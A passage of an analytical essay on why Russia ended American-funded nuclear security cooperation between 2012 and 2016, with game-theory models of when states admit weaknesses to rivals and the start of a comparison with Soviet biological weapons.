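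American officials told the newspaper Kommersant that the Russians had given them similar reasons in private. According to RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement*, the Russians said they no longer needed the money and stressed the importance of guarding state secrets. In the 1990s Russian officials had admitted to problems in private that they denied in public. In 2012 they gave much the same reasons in both settings, which is some evidence that they meant them.

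Many Americans thought Russia was bargaining. The US ambassador, Michael McFaul, said the cooperation might change form but would continue in substance. Lugar's spokesman told Bellona that negotiations had gone like this before. Michelle Cann, a budget analyst at an American nuclear security group, was less sure. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Uncooperative threat reduction* (2012), she accepted that the agreement, which dated from the early 1990s, needed updating, but complained that Russia would not say what changes it wanted. Russia had recently expelled the US Agency for International Development, and she feared that "amending" the agreement was a pretext for ending it. She thought Russia had the money to take over the work but doubted its resolve.

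### What had Russia gained, and what had it paid?

The two sides did not agree on how much money Russia had received. Buzhinsky gives an American figure of about $9 billion over 20 years and a Russian figure of $4.5 billion, which excludes money that went to American contractors and administration. Elsewhere in the essay he puts the contractors' share at about 40%, which would leave $5.4 billion. Russia's Foreign Ministry said about $5 billion. Some of Buzhinsky's other figures are too high. For example, he says that Russia received $508 million in 2012, but this was the Pentagon's budget for the whole program, which also covered other countries.

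Buzhinsky's list of results has the same problem. It includes 902 intercontinental missiles, 33 nuclear submarines and 194 nuclear test tunnels, but most of those tunnels were in Kazakhstan. Two items were clearly Russian gains, the American-funded security at 25 missile-force stores and at 50 naval sites. He also counts 578 train shipments of nuclear weapons. He expected that replacing the program would cost Russia $300 million to $400 million a year for some time. In October 2012 the Russian government was already looking for money to continue the disarmament projects, according to the Belfer Center's *Russia in Review* (2012).

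In return Russia had accepted audits at sites that were strictly secret in Soviet times, and given Americans immunities and exemptions from tax and customs checks. Buzhinsky finds the liability clause, which covered even deliberate harm, the most odious part of the agreement. Russia asked several times to change it, and the United States refused at every renewal. Citing a 1992 speech by Mikhailov, Buzhinsky also claims that the Americans at first demanded control over Russia's military nuclear research, and repayment in oil, until Russia refused. The conditions in the 1991 law include neither demand, so if American officials made them, they did so in the negotiations.

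The damage to Russia's standing is harder to measure, but Buzhinsky thinks it was enough on its own to justify leaving. Russia had taken on a larger role in the world, he writes, and could not go on receiving American aid under discriminatory terms. David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote a book on the Soviet weapons programs, similarly told Arms Control Today that he thought a "pent-up sense of being dependent" had finally surfaced.

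Buzhinsky concludes that the program's benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks while Russia was in economic crisis, but that by 2013 it had served its purpose and was no longer worth the risk of leaks. I think this is fair, because the terms were about as intrusive in 2012 as in 1999, but Russia needed the program much less.

### Did the United States use what it learned against Russia?

Russian intelligence officers assigned to the nuclear institutes called the American visits "nuclear tourism" and often saw the aid as cover for gathering secrets. *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Cooperation Drawing to a Close*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that they watched the visiting teams at the sites and in restaurants. The article calls their suspicion mistaken because the Energy Department told its staff never to do anything provocative on a visit, but this is weak evidence,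 since staff could have followed that rule and still reported what they saw to American intelligence agencies.

Buzhinsky's testimony is better evidence because he had no reason to defend the Americans. He says Defence Ministry representatives sometimes complained that without the program the United States would never have learned so much about the Northern Fleet and its warhead storage, so some military leaders wanted to end it at once. But he thinks the inspectors did not learn very much, because they saw only the perimeters of secret sites. This fits what the Americans say they inspected, though they still learned where the sites were.

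In the statements reported here, neither Buzhinsky nor Ryabkov cites a case in which the United States used this information to harm Russia. If the FSB had caught an inspector spying, the government would have had good reason to say so in 2012, when it was leaving the agreement and accusing the American ambassador of inciting revolution. Its silence makes crude misuse unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against quiet uses, such as adding a warhead storage site to a list of targets, which Russia would probably never have discovered.

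The program did help Americans pursue Russian officials for theft. In May 2005 Swiss authorities arrested Adamov, the former minister of atomic energy, on American charges of diverting $9 million from an Energy Department security project. Switzerland sent him to Russia, where a court convicted him of fraud and gave him a prison sentence that was later suspended. The American case was about stolen money and did not exploit Russia's weakness, but the prospect of Adamov answering questions in an American court is unlikely to have improved the FSB's opinion of the program.

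The United States exploited Russia's need for the program more openly than it exploited anything it learned through the program. It suspended talks on closing nuclear buildings in 2000 because of Iran, and froze new projects in 2002 because of chemical and biological weapons. Both times, it tried to use nuclear security aid to change Russian policy on another issue. Russia was vulnerable to this pressure because it depended on the money, and would have been even if no American had ever seen a warhead storage site.

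### What the Americans complained about

American critics had argued since 1991 that the aid would let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that members of Congress returned to this argument many times. Buzhinsky unintentionally gives it partial support when he writes that the program saved Russia considerable sums and that its end might force the government to revise parts of the defence budget. If so, American money had freed Russian money for other uses, but that does not prove that Russia would have spent it on security without the aid. If Smith was right that the Kremlin gave old warheads a low priority, some of the fences would not have been built.

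Waste and theft were easier to show. Roth reports that in 2010 Russia dismissed the commander of a warhead storage site, who was reportedly accused of stealing American money meant for security upgrades. Some American equipment fell into disrepair. In 2006, staff from several nuclear sites told American officials that they doubted they could maintain the upgrades without further aid. When the United States withdrew money from certain sites, the Russian government did not replace it.

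The two countries also disagreed about when the job would be done. Some Russian experts argued that the cooperation had met all its objectives. Americans pointed out that Russian regulations did not require plants to run analyses that would detect someone stealing small amounts over a long period, as Smirnov did with uranium in 1992. American experts used "sustainability" to mean a security program that kept improving, while some Russians used it to mean keeping the donated equipment working.

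The United States and Russia also disagreed about Iran. American law restricted dealings with organisations that Washington believed were helping Iran's weapons programs, and Russia thought these concerns were unjustified, according to the National Academies' *Impediments and Their Causes*.

The Obama administration wanted to stay despite these complaints. According to Cann, the Pentagon and the Energy Department spent nearly $650 million on threat reduction in Russia in 2012, and the administration asked for about $500 million for 2013.

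### The narrower agreement of June 2013

The umbrella agreement expired in June 2013. On 14 June the two governments signed its replacement, a protocol to a 2003 agreement under which Russia, the United States and several European countries cleaned up nuclear waste and spent fuel. Russia had always considered the 2003 agreement fairer.

Buzhinsky was pleased with the new terms. They covered liability for deliberate nuclear damage, on which the Americans had refused to compromise for 20 years. Where Russian law restricted access to a site, officials would work out "joint, flexible and mutually acceptable procedures" that did not require an American to be there. In the 1990s the Pentagon had accepted a camera in a locked box as an awkward exception, but now Russia had a general right to such arrangements. Buzhinsky concludes that the United States had in effect given up its rule that American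 inspectors must visit the sites it paid for.

Technology had already made some visits unnecessary. In October 2012 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency closed its monitoring office in the Urals city of Novouralsk ahead of schedule because American instruments could do the work unattended.

Russia left its Defence Ministry out of the protocol. This ended American work on warhead storage and transport, and cancelled planned training, testing and maintenance. The protocol also left out chemical weapons. Work with Rosatom could continue, with many projects scheduled to run until 2018, but Roth says Russian agencies dragged out the change between agreements for many months.

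### From Crimea to the notice of December 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States suspended most cooperation with Russia. It kept the work on nuclear security, arms control and nonproliferation because that work served American interests, but it halted a joint working group on nuclear energy and security. In May the Energy Department told Russian scientists they could no longer do research in its laboratories, and told American scientists not to do research in Russian ones. Committees in Congress began drafting bans on spending in Russia, including spending on nuclear security.

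Roth finds it unsurprising that Russia then ended the cooperation the Americans valued, since the Americans had ended the cooperation Russia valued. In October Russia told the United States it would not attend the next nuclear security summit. On 16 December officials from both countries met in Moscow and signed a three-page agreement ending most of the joint work, according to the Boston Globe report that DefenceTalk summarises.

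Congress voted the same month to withhold the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for securing nuclear material in Russia, as Arms Control Today's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) reports. Money from earlier years would still have paid for a substantial amount of work, so the vote did not force Russia to pull back. But it made it hard for the United States to claim that only Russia had lost interest.

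The notice ended American-funded work throughout the weapons complex, at every plant that processed nuclear material in bulk, and at all but a few of the other sites with large amounts of it. Upgrades at eight Rosatom sites were unfinished, and an Energy Department spokesman said Russia would pay for the remaining work itself. Nunn and Lugar called the decision "short-sighted". Rosatom said it would resume cooperation when the Americans were ready, "strictly on the basis of equality, mutual benefit, and respect".

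Matthew Bunn told The World (2015) that the arrangement was no longer "politically sustainable" in Russia. In the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, he listed the work that survived. American experts could still work with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator and at a handful of sites outside Rosatom and the Defence Ministry, the largest of them the Kurchatov Institute. The two countries also kept returning Russian-made highly enriched uranium from other countries to Russia. According to Space Daily, Rosatom said that Russia had taken back 2,136 kilograms since 2002, enough for about 85 weapons.

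### What is left

More of the cooperation ended in October 2016. Putin, citing unfriendly American policy, suspended an agreement under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Two days later the Russian government suspended the 2013 agreement on nuclear research and ended joint work on converting Russian research reactors to uranium unusable in bombs (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States*, 2016). Hecker (2016) called Moscow's "wholesale withdrawal" from nuclear cooperation alarming.

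In 2026 the main things left inside Russia are the fences, cameras, detectors and accounting systems that the United States paid for and can no longer inspect. According to the GAO review summarised by HSToday, little is known about security at these sites, including how far Russia has maintained the improvements. Moscow said it could pay for all the necessary work, but American officials told the Pulitzer Center that they had no way to verify this. The United States therefore knows less about Russian nuclear security than it did in 2008, although the sites were probably much better protected when the Americans left than in the 1990s.

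### Which explanation fits the dates?

Money explains why Russia could afford to refuse American aid, but not when it did. Russia was much richer in 2005 than in 1998, mostly because of oil, yet it let in more Americans. It gave up the aid in December 2014, when its economy was in trouble.

The amount of work remaining fits the decision of 2013 better. The Americans had finished at the 12th GUMO's storage sites by 2009, and Buzhinsky says that the program had met its whole target for protecting warhead stores. The Defence Ministry had little more to gain, and Russia left it out of the new agreement, while Rosatom, which still had unfinished buildings, stayed in. But this does not explain 2014, when Russia stopped the work at eight sites before it was complete.

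Bad relations did not always reduce access. Russia fought a war with Georgia in August 2008, and Bush withdrew a civilian nuclear agreement from Congress in response. The security work went on, and in November the Americans announced that the upgrades at Mayak were complete. In 2010, when Obama was trying to improve relations, Russia announced that it would leave the international centre that gave grants to former weapons scientists. Roth thinks things got worse when Putin returned as president in 2012, convinced that the United States was working to undermine him. Russia refused to renew the security agreement five months after his inauguration, so the timing fits, but the liability dispute had nearly ended that agreement in 2006, when he was also president.

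Fear of espionage and resentment of American terms go back much further than 2012. Primakov warned Yeltsin about American motives in 1992, and Russian officials had objected to the liability clause since the 1990s. Objections that old cannot explain a change in 2012 unless something else made them more persuasive. The program's supporters probably had less reason to defend it by then. In 2006 the agencies that benefited from it won the argument. By 2012 the Defence Ministry already had its fences, so an FSB officer who complained about foreigners at secret sites would have met less resistance. No Russian record of the 2012 debate is available to confirm this.

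Resentment helps explain why Russia asked for different terms on liability and access. Russia got those terms but still ended the new agreement 18 months later, so the terms could not have been the whole problem.

The lack of reciprocity best explains what happened in 2014. Russians had complained for years that they were not equal partners in planning the security of their own sites. Buzhinsky also complains that the Americans wanted access to Russian biological sites but refused visits to their own, saying the United States had no military biological program to inspect. The relationship could have been more equal. In the 1990s Russian experts found a serious bug in American software for tracking nuclear material, which could make material disappear from the records, and Bunn says their work benefited both countries. In 2014 the United States stopped the scientific and energy cooperation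 that Russia wanted and tried to keep only the security work that it wanted itself.

Russia probably would have ended the American aid within a few years even without the war in Ukraine, since many of Rosatom's projects were due to finish by 2018. The war more likely determined how the cooperation ended. Without it, the two countries might have finished work at the eight sites and kept exchanging visits as equals, and Americans would still have some idea of whether the equipment works.

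## When does it pay to admit a weakness to a rival?

Russia let in American inspectors when it was poor and afraid of theft, and sent most of them home once it had money and new fences. To judge whether another government would do the same, we need to know more generally when admitting a weakness is worthwhile. Political scientists and economists have worked out several parts of the answer, though mostly to explain why governments and firms exaggerate, conceal or keep quiet.

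### Why rivals misstate their strength

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts with the puzzle of why wars happen. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two states are disputing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

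Rational governments can disagree about who would win a war because each knows things about its own forces that the other does not. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that they don't, because each also wants a good settlement. A government that looks strong gets better terms, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength. It also has a reason to conceal its plans, since revealing them may make it fight less well.

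A rival's plain statements are nearly worthless as evidence when it has a reason to bluff. Suppose one state is deciding how much disputed land to seize, and asks the other how hard it would fight. If the answer could affect the decision, the other state would always give whichever answer led to the smallest seizure, so the first state ignores it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops.

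Sharing information can also destroy its value. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win.

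The incentives to misrepresent that Fearon describes apply to facts that affect how a war would go. Russia in the 1990s therefore had good reason to hide or exaggerate the condition of its missiles and submarines. It had much less reason to lie about the fence around a store of old warheads.

The request for aid, however, created a new reason to lie. A government that wants money gains by sounding desperate, and it can easily write a letter describing unguarded plutonium. By Fearon's reasoning, Washington should have given such letters little weight. Visits were better evidence. The Americans who went to Obninsk could see that the rooms where staff handled bomb material had openings onto the street, which would have been hard to fake. Russian officials also gave up some pride and secrecy by allowing the visits, so they were unlikely to invite Americans in merely to support a false story.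 American demands for access protected the money and also helped make Russia's admissions believable.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The same is probably true of admissions of weakness. Maslin's agreements were signed in 1995 because of a visit that no theory of incentives could have predicted.

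### Why a strong state may pretend to be weak

An admission of weakness can also be a trick. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, points out that a strong state wants to look strong while bargaining, but would rather look weak if bargaining fails, so that its enemy is unprepared for the fight.

His main example is China's entry into the Korean War. By late November 1950 China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. They hid by day, and if a unit had to march in daylight, its officers could shoot any man who moved while aircraft were overhead. The American command estimated that it faced no more than 70,000 Chinese volunteers. It attacked on 24 November, and the Chinese counterattack shattered its offensive. China could have tried to deter the Americans by showing them its army, but American aircraft could then have bombed the troops before they fought, and the Americans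 might have sent more troops of their own.

Slantchev models this as a game in which a player who is either strong or weak demands a share of a prize. His opponent, who does not know whether he is strong or weak, accepts or refuses. If she refuses, they fight, but she can first buy extra forces, which are worth the cost only if he is strong.

In an invented example, a weak player wins 30% of wars if his opponent does not arm and 25% if she does, while a strong player wins 80% and 50%. Arming uses resources of hers worth a tenth of the prize, and each side loses another tenth if they fight. Arming lowers a weak player's chances by only five percentage points, which is less than she gives up to arm, but it lowers a strong player's by 30. She should therefore arm if she thinks he is more than 20% likely to be strong.

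Suppose she initially puts the chance that he is strong at 40%. In Slantchev's solution, a strong player openly demands 70% of the prize five times in eight. The other three times he asks for half, as a weak player would. He does this just often enough that she lowers her estimate to 20% when he asks for half, so she does not arm. She refuses the large demand two times in three but accepts the smaller one. A strong player would do even better if she refused the smaller one, because he would expect 70% of the prize, after costs, from fighting an unprepared opponent.

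Slantchev finds, surprisingly, that the more a successful deception would hurt the opponent, the less often the strong player attempts it, because the opponent arms on less suspicion.

Feigning weakness helps a state when it makes a rival prepare less. Convincing Americans that Russian storage sites lacked alarms would not have made a surprise attack easier, because the United States kept its nuclear forces regardless of how well it thought Russia guarded those sites. Russia could more plausibly have pretended to be poor. If the government secretly had money for fences, American aid would have let it spend that money on weapons, as critics in the Senate feared. Inspectors could not rule this out by visiting a site, because a broken fence looks the same whether the government cannot afford to mend it or prefers to buy missiles.

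### What silence gives away

Economists have studied a simpler situation, in which someone can hide information but cannot lie about it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about his product. The law or a product demonstration keeps him from misreporting them, but he may leave some out. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect when he is withholding something, she assumes that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to tell her everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) reached a similar result.

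Suppose ten storage sites have security scores from 1 to 10, and each director wants outsiders to think well of their site. If every site is closed, outsiders assume that each has the average score, 5.5. The director of the site that scores 10 therefore opens it. The average of the rest falls to 5, so the director of the site that scores 9 opens it too. This continues until only the worst site is closed. Its director gains nothing by opening it, because outsiders already know it is the worst.

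If Russia had been in this position, General Habiger's good impression of the sites he toured should have made every closed site look bad, and the closed sites should have opened one by one. But most of the buildings in the weapons complex that needed work stayed closed.

Opening a site had a downside, and economists who followed Grossman and Milgrom examined how a downside affects disclosure. Suppose that a director who opens any of the ten sites loses the equivalent of 3 points, because visitors learn other secrets while they are there. The sites that score 8 or more still open, those that score 6 or less stay closed, and the site that scores 7 could go either way. Outsiders then can't tell whether a closed site is terrible or fairly good. If the loss is 5 points, no site opens, because even the best would be left with 5, less than the 5.5 that outsiders would assume if it stayed closed.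 A Russian plant that assembled warheads probably faced a loss of that sort, so the Americans could learn little about the quality of its guards from its locked gate.

Silence is also hard to interpret when outsiders do not know whether the owner has the information. Soviet plutonium records had gaps, so a director who did not report how much plutonium he had may not have known.

Russia also differed from Milgrom's salesman, who wants every buyer to think well of his product, because it had two audiences. A director asking for aid wanted the Americans to think his site's security was poor, but he wanted his superiors and the newspapers to think it was good. If directors had cared only about American money, the worst-guarded sites would have opened first, and a site that asked for nothing would have looked safe. If they had cared only about their reputations, the best-guarded sites would have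 opened first, and a site that stayed closed would have looked unsafe. Russian officials who described problems in private and denied them in public were serving both audiences. The Americans could learn less from an official's silence because they could not tell which audience he had in mind.

### When openness becomes dangerous

Inspectors may see things they did not come to look at. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They estimate that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries.

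In one model of arms control, one state might secretly build weapons and another wants to be sure it does not. The second state offers the first better terms in some dispute and withdraws them if it catches the first cheating. This works only if detection is likely enough that the first state would rather keep the better terms than take the risk. The faster the first state can build the weapons, and the more they look like civilian goods, the more closely the second has to watch. But the second state also learns from inspections where the first's bases are and how strong the forces there look. If it could learn enough that it may prefer to attack or build more weapons of its own, the first state will refuse to let inspectors in.

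A deal is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to satisfy the inspectors. Suppose the inspectors need a 60% chance of catching a violation, but the inspected state would be in danger if it allowed them more than 40%. A compromise at 50% would satisfy neither. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspectors could learn only whether the state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on which other secrets the inspectors would see in the same place.

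Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. The Admiralty had accepted the low stocks only because other countries did not know about them. At a 1933 cabinet committee meeting, ministers worried that inspectors, by "disclosing the nakedness of the land", would show France that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

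Iraq suffered much more for its refusal. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. They reasoned like Milgrom's buyer, but opening up would have been very dangerous for Saddam, so his refusal was much weaker evidence than they thought.

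The Soviet Union and the United States got round the problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed permanent access to only one production plant, where a sensor would detect any banned missile leaving but would not reveal the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their military objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. An inspector might embarrass the generals without making the country less safe. Smith gives a similar explanation for why 12th GUMO officers resisted American visits.

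Russia first opened sites where there were few other secrets to see, which fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. Their argument also helps explain why Russia accepted a camera in a locked box and inspections limited to the perimeter, which gave the Americans enough proof to keep paying and not much else. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could do the same by reporting only whether a state had kept its word, but Iraq's experience shows why states may not trust one.

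An aid program is also easier to check than an arms treaty. An inspector enforcing a ban has to be confident that no weapons are hidden anywhere, while an auditor only has to find what the United States paid for, such as a fence. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many supporters of binding arms control decided in the 1990s that Cooperative Threat Reduction and voluntary openness could reduce shared nuclear dangers faster. That was partly true because auditors needed to see so little. At Mayak, Americans wanted proof that the plutonium had come from warheads, and the two governments again ran into the difficulty of verifying an arms treaty.

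### A condition for disclosure

We can combine these arguments into a rough rule. Call the state with the weakness the owner. It should tell its rival, in exchange for help, if

(q − q′)L + T > (1 − k)eX + S

The letters stand for:

- **q** and **q′**: the chance of a disaster, such as the theft of a bomb, without the rival's help and with it.
- **L**: what the disaster would cost the owner.
- **T**: the other value of the aid, such as wages, equipment and contracts.
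- **k**: the chance that the rival already knows about the weakness.
- **e**: the chance that the rival exploits what it learns.
- **X**: what the owner would lose if the rival did so.
- **S**: the political cost of admitting the weakness, including embarrassment and resentment.

The left side is what the owner gains from help, and the right side is what it risks by telling the rival something new, plus the harm to its pride. The factor (1 − k) is there because the owner gives nothing away by admitting a weakness the rival already knows about.

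The rival has to want to help as well. It should do so if

(q − q′)M − C > G

where M is what the disaster would cost the rival, C is the cost of the aid, and G is what the rival would gain by exploiting the weakness. A bomb stolen in Russia might have gone off in New York, so M was large for the United States.

Both conditions have to hold, and they are connected. When the rival has much more to gain from preventing the disaster than from exploiting the weakness, the owner can expect it to behave better, so e should be low. But e will not be zero, because a rival can secretly exploit the weakness while helping to fix it. The United States could have paid for a site's fences and also put the site on a list of targets.

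The owner should apply the rule separately to each piece of information, such as the state of a fence and its location.

### 1992 and 2012 in invented numbers

I invented the numbers below to illustrate how the parts of the rule combine. I chose them to fit what we know about Russia in 1992 and 2012, so they do not test the rule. The unit is arbitrary, and L is 100 in both years.

| Term | 1992 | 2012 |
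|---|---|---|
| q, chance of disaster without help | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| q′, chance of disaster with help | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L, cost of the disaster | 100 | 100 |
| T, other value of the aid | 5 | 1 |
| k, chance the rival knows already | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| e, chance of exploitation | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| X, loss from exploitation | 100 | 100 |
| S, political cost | 2 | 4 |
| **Gain from disclosure** | **9** | **1.5** |
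| **Cost of disclosure** | **3.5** | **5** |

In 1992, American help lowers the chance of disaster by four percentage points, which is worth 4, and the rest of the aid is worth 5, for a total gain of 9. The expected loss from exploitation is 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5 and the political damage is 2, for a total loss of 3.5, so Russia should open up. By 2012, the fences are built and Russia can pay for its own guards, so American help lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. The gain is now 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 4 = 5, so Russia should refuse.

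The balance moves by 9 units, from 5.5 in favour of disclosure to 3.5 against it. The other value of the aid falls by 4, the reduction in risk shrinks by 3.5, and the political damage grows by 2. The expected loss from exploitation falls by 0.5, even though exploitation is twice as likely, because by 2012 the Americans already know most of what they could learn.

None of these changes alone would have ended the cooperation. Starting from 1992, if only T falls to 1, Russia gains 5 at a cost of 3.5 and still opens its sites. If only q falls to 0.015, it gains 5.5 and still opens them. If both fall, it gains 1.5 and refuses. Starting from 2012, restoring T to its old level would be just enough to bring back the cooperation, since Russia would gain 5.5 at a cost of 5. Restoring the old political cost would not, because Russia would gain 1.5 at a cost of 3. If the numbers are roughly right, politer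 American terms alone could not have saved the program.

In 2012, Russian officials said they were worried about secrets, and the low exploitation term may understate that concern. The Americans might not have seen equipment or buildings that Russia had added since their last visits. Lowering k to 0.5 raises the exploitation term from 1 to 5, which gives Russia even more reason to refuse.

The rule also shows why Russia could admit to bad fences in the 1990s without giving the locations of its sites. Suppose that in 1992 the Americans knew nothing about a certain site, so k was zero, and an attacker who knew its location could do twice as much harm, so X was 200. The loss from telling them would be 1 × 0.05 × 200 + 2 = 12, which is more than the 9 that the aid was worth. Russia should therefore ask for the fence and keep the location secret.

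Now take the American side. Suppose a disaster would do the United States 100 units of harm, aid costs 1 and exploiting the weakness is worth 1. These numbers are also invented. In 1992 the reduced risk is worth 4, or 3 after paying for the aid, so the United States should help. With the 2012 risks, the reduction is worth only 0.5, less than the cost of the aid. Yet the Obama administration wanted to continue, possibly because Americans doubted that Russia would maintain the equipment and so thought the danger was higher than Russians did. If they put q at 0.04, continued help was worth 3, which was a good reason to stay. Even at that figure, though, Russia would gain only 4 from disclosure and lose 5, so the two governments could have agreed completely about the danger and still disagreed about the program.

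### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats disclosure as a single decision, but Russia disclosed its weaknesses in many small steps over about twenty years. Fearon notes that plain statements can become believable when states deal with each other often enough to build reputations. By starting with containers and railcars, Russia could see how the Americans behaved before it risked showing them a storage site. A small disclosure may be worth making for what it reveals about the rival, even if the aid it brings is worth little.

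The prospect of future access also gives the rival a reason not to exploit the weaknesses it sees. That reason is weaker when the owner would never discover the exploitation or when the program is about to end.

Weaknesses that the aid can fix are also safer to admit than permanent ones. Once Russia had put up a new fence, it no longer mattered much that the Americans had seen the old one. But they still knew where the site was after the inspections stopped. An owner who reveals a site's location therefore has to consider how the rival might behave decades later.

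**Divided governments.** Fearon says in a note that "rational unitary-actor explanations" might be a more accurate label for his subject, since he treats each state as a single person. The rule does the same, but within a government one agency may get the money while another takes the blame. Imagine a Russian security service in 1992 that receives none of the contracts and suffers twice the political cost. Disclosure is worth 4 to the service and costs it 5.5, so it objects. A ministry that benefits from the contracts gains 9 at a cost of 3.5, so it is in favour. The two can disagree about disclosure even if they agree on every fact about the danger.

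Whether the country then admits the weakness depends on who decides. Soviet leaders overruled their generals on missile inspections in the 1980s, and Kasyanov seems to have overruled Russian security officials in 2002. The balance between the benefits and risks of disclosure can also change while the danger stays the same, as it probably did once the Defence Ministry had its fences.

**Overstated weakness.** The rule assumes that both sides know how likely a disaster is, but an owner who wants aid has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Suppose the true chance of disaster without help is 0.025. With the invented American numbers, the reduction in risk is worth 1.5 to the United States, which leaves 0.5 after it pays for the aid. The United States could gain 1 from exploiting the weakness, so it would not help. If Russia claims that the chance is 0.05 and the United States believes it, the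 United States would help.

The Americans should expect this and discount what they hear, and then even an honest owner may not get help. The owner can offer better proof, but that may mean showing the rival more than is safe, so Coe and Vaynman's problem arises in aid programs too.

Even a true claim of weakness can cause trouble, because the owner has a reason to keep the danger high, as the Russian sites that held on to their uranium did.

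**Pressure on the owner.** Even when the rival already knows about a weakness, and the factor (1 − k) therefore makes the owner's loss small, the rival can exploit the owner's dependence on the aid, as the United States did over Iran in 2000. We could add a separate term for this. In the 1992 example, a value of 3 would bring the right side to 6.5, still less than 9. In 2012, the added term would have made refusal even more attractive.

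**Punishment for concealment.** The rule leaves out the chance that a rival discovers a hidden weakness and punishes the owner for hiding it. We can account for this by adding the probability of discovery times the size of the punishment to the left side. In the 2012 example, Russia would prefer to disclose only if this product were more than 3.5, as it would be with a 40% chance of a punishment worth 10.

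The United States seldom punished Russia for hiding a weakness. Minatom, Russia's atomic energy ministry, denied thefts that foreign police had proved, and American aid kept growing. Heavier punishment might have made Russia more open, but Iraq shows the risk. A rival that cannot see inside a government may punish it when it is hiding something other than what the rival suspects. Threats can also make opening up politically harder, because a government that discloses under pressure seems to be surrendering.

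Washington imposed the 2002 freeze, its clearest attempt to punish secrecy, because of doubts about Russia's chemical and biological weapons. That same year, Russia agreed to open some of its warhead storage sites, so the freeze reduced the reward for openness about warheads while punishing secrecy about other weapons.

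## Does the pattern hold for biological weapons, China and Pakistan?

The condition for disclosure comes from the history of Russia's nuclear sites, so those sites cannot also test it. Russia's biological weapons are a better test. Russia was just as poor and faced the same rival in the same decade, but it never opened its military biological laboratories to the Americans.

### Russia's illegal weapons

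The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop or produce biological weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were its depositaries, the states that keep a treaty's official documents. The Soviet Union broke it, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation it had created in 1973 as a civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed scores of people. Soviet officials blamed natural causes. American intelligence analysts disagreed from 1980, but some allies and independent experts thought their evidence was thin, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

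In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. President Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, confronted Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information, and in 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British experts to see Biopreparat's sites. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in the visits, describes these events in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

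The governments negotiated at length over the size of the team, its vaccinations and the boundaries of each site, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors toured four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories, claiming that quarantine rules required it. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

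Yeltsin was more forthcoming. In April 1992 he banned the illegal work by decree, and by June he had publicly admitted that military researchers caused the Sverdlovsk epidemic. He had been the region's Communist Party chief during the epidemic, so the admission may have been awkward for him. A senior American official called the change "dramatic" but added that Washington did not accept everything the Russians claimed, in remarks republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

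That September, officials of the three countries met in Moscow and confirmed "their commitment to full compliance" with the convention, according to the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia agreed that the other two could visit any non-military biological site at any time, as long as they respected commercial secrets, but it gave them no such right for military sites.

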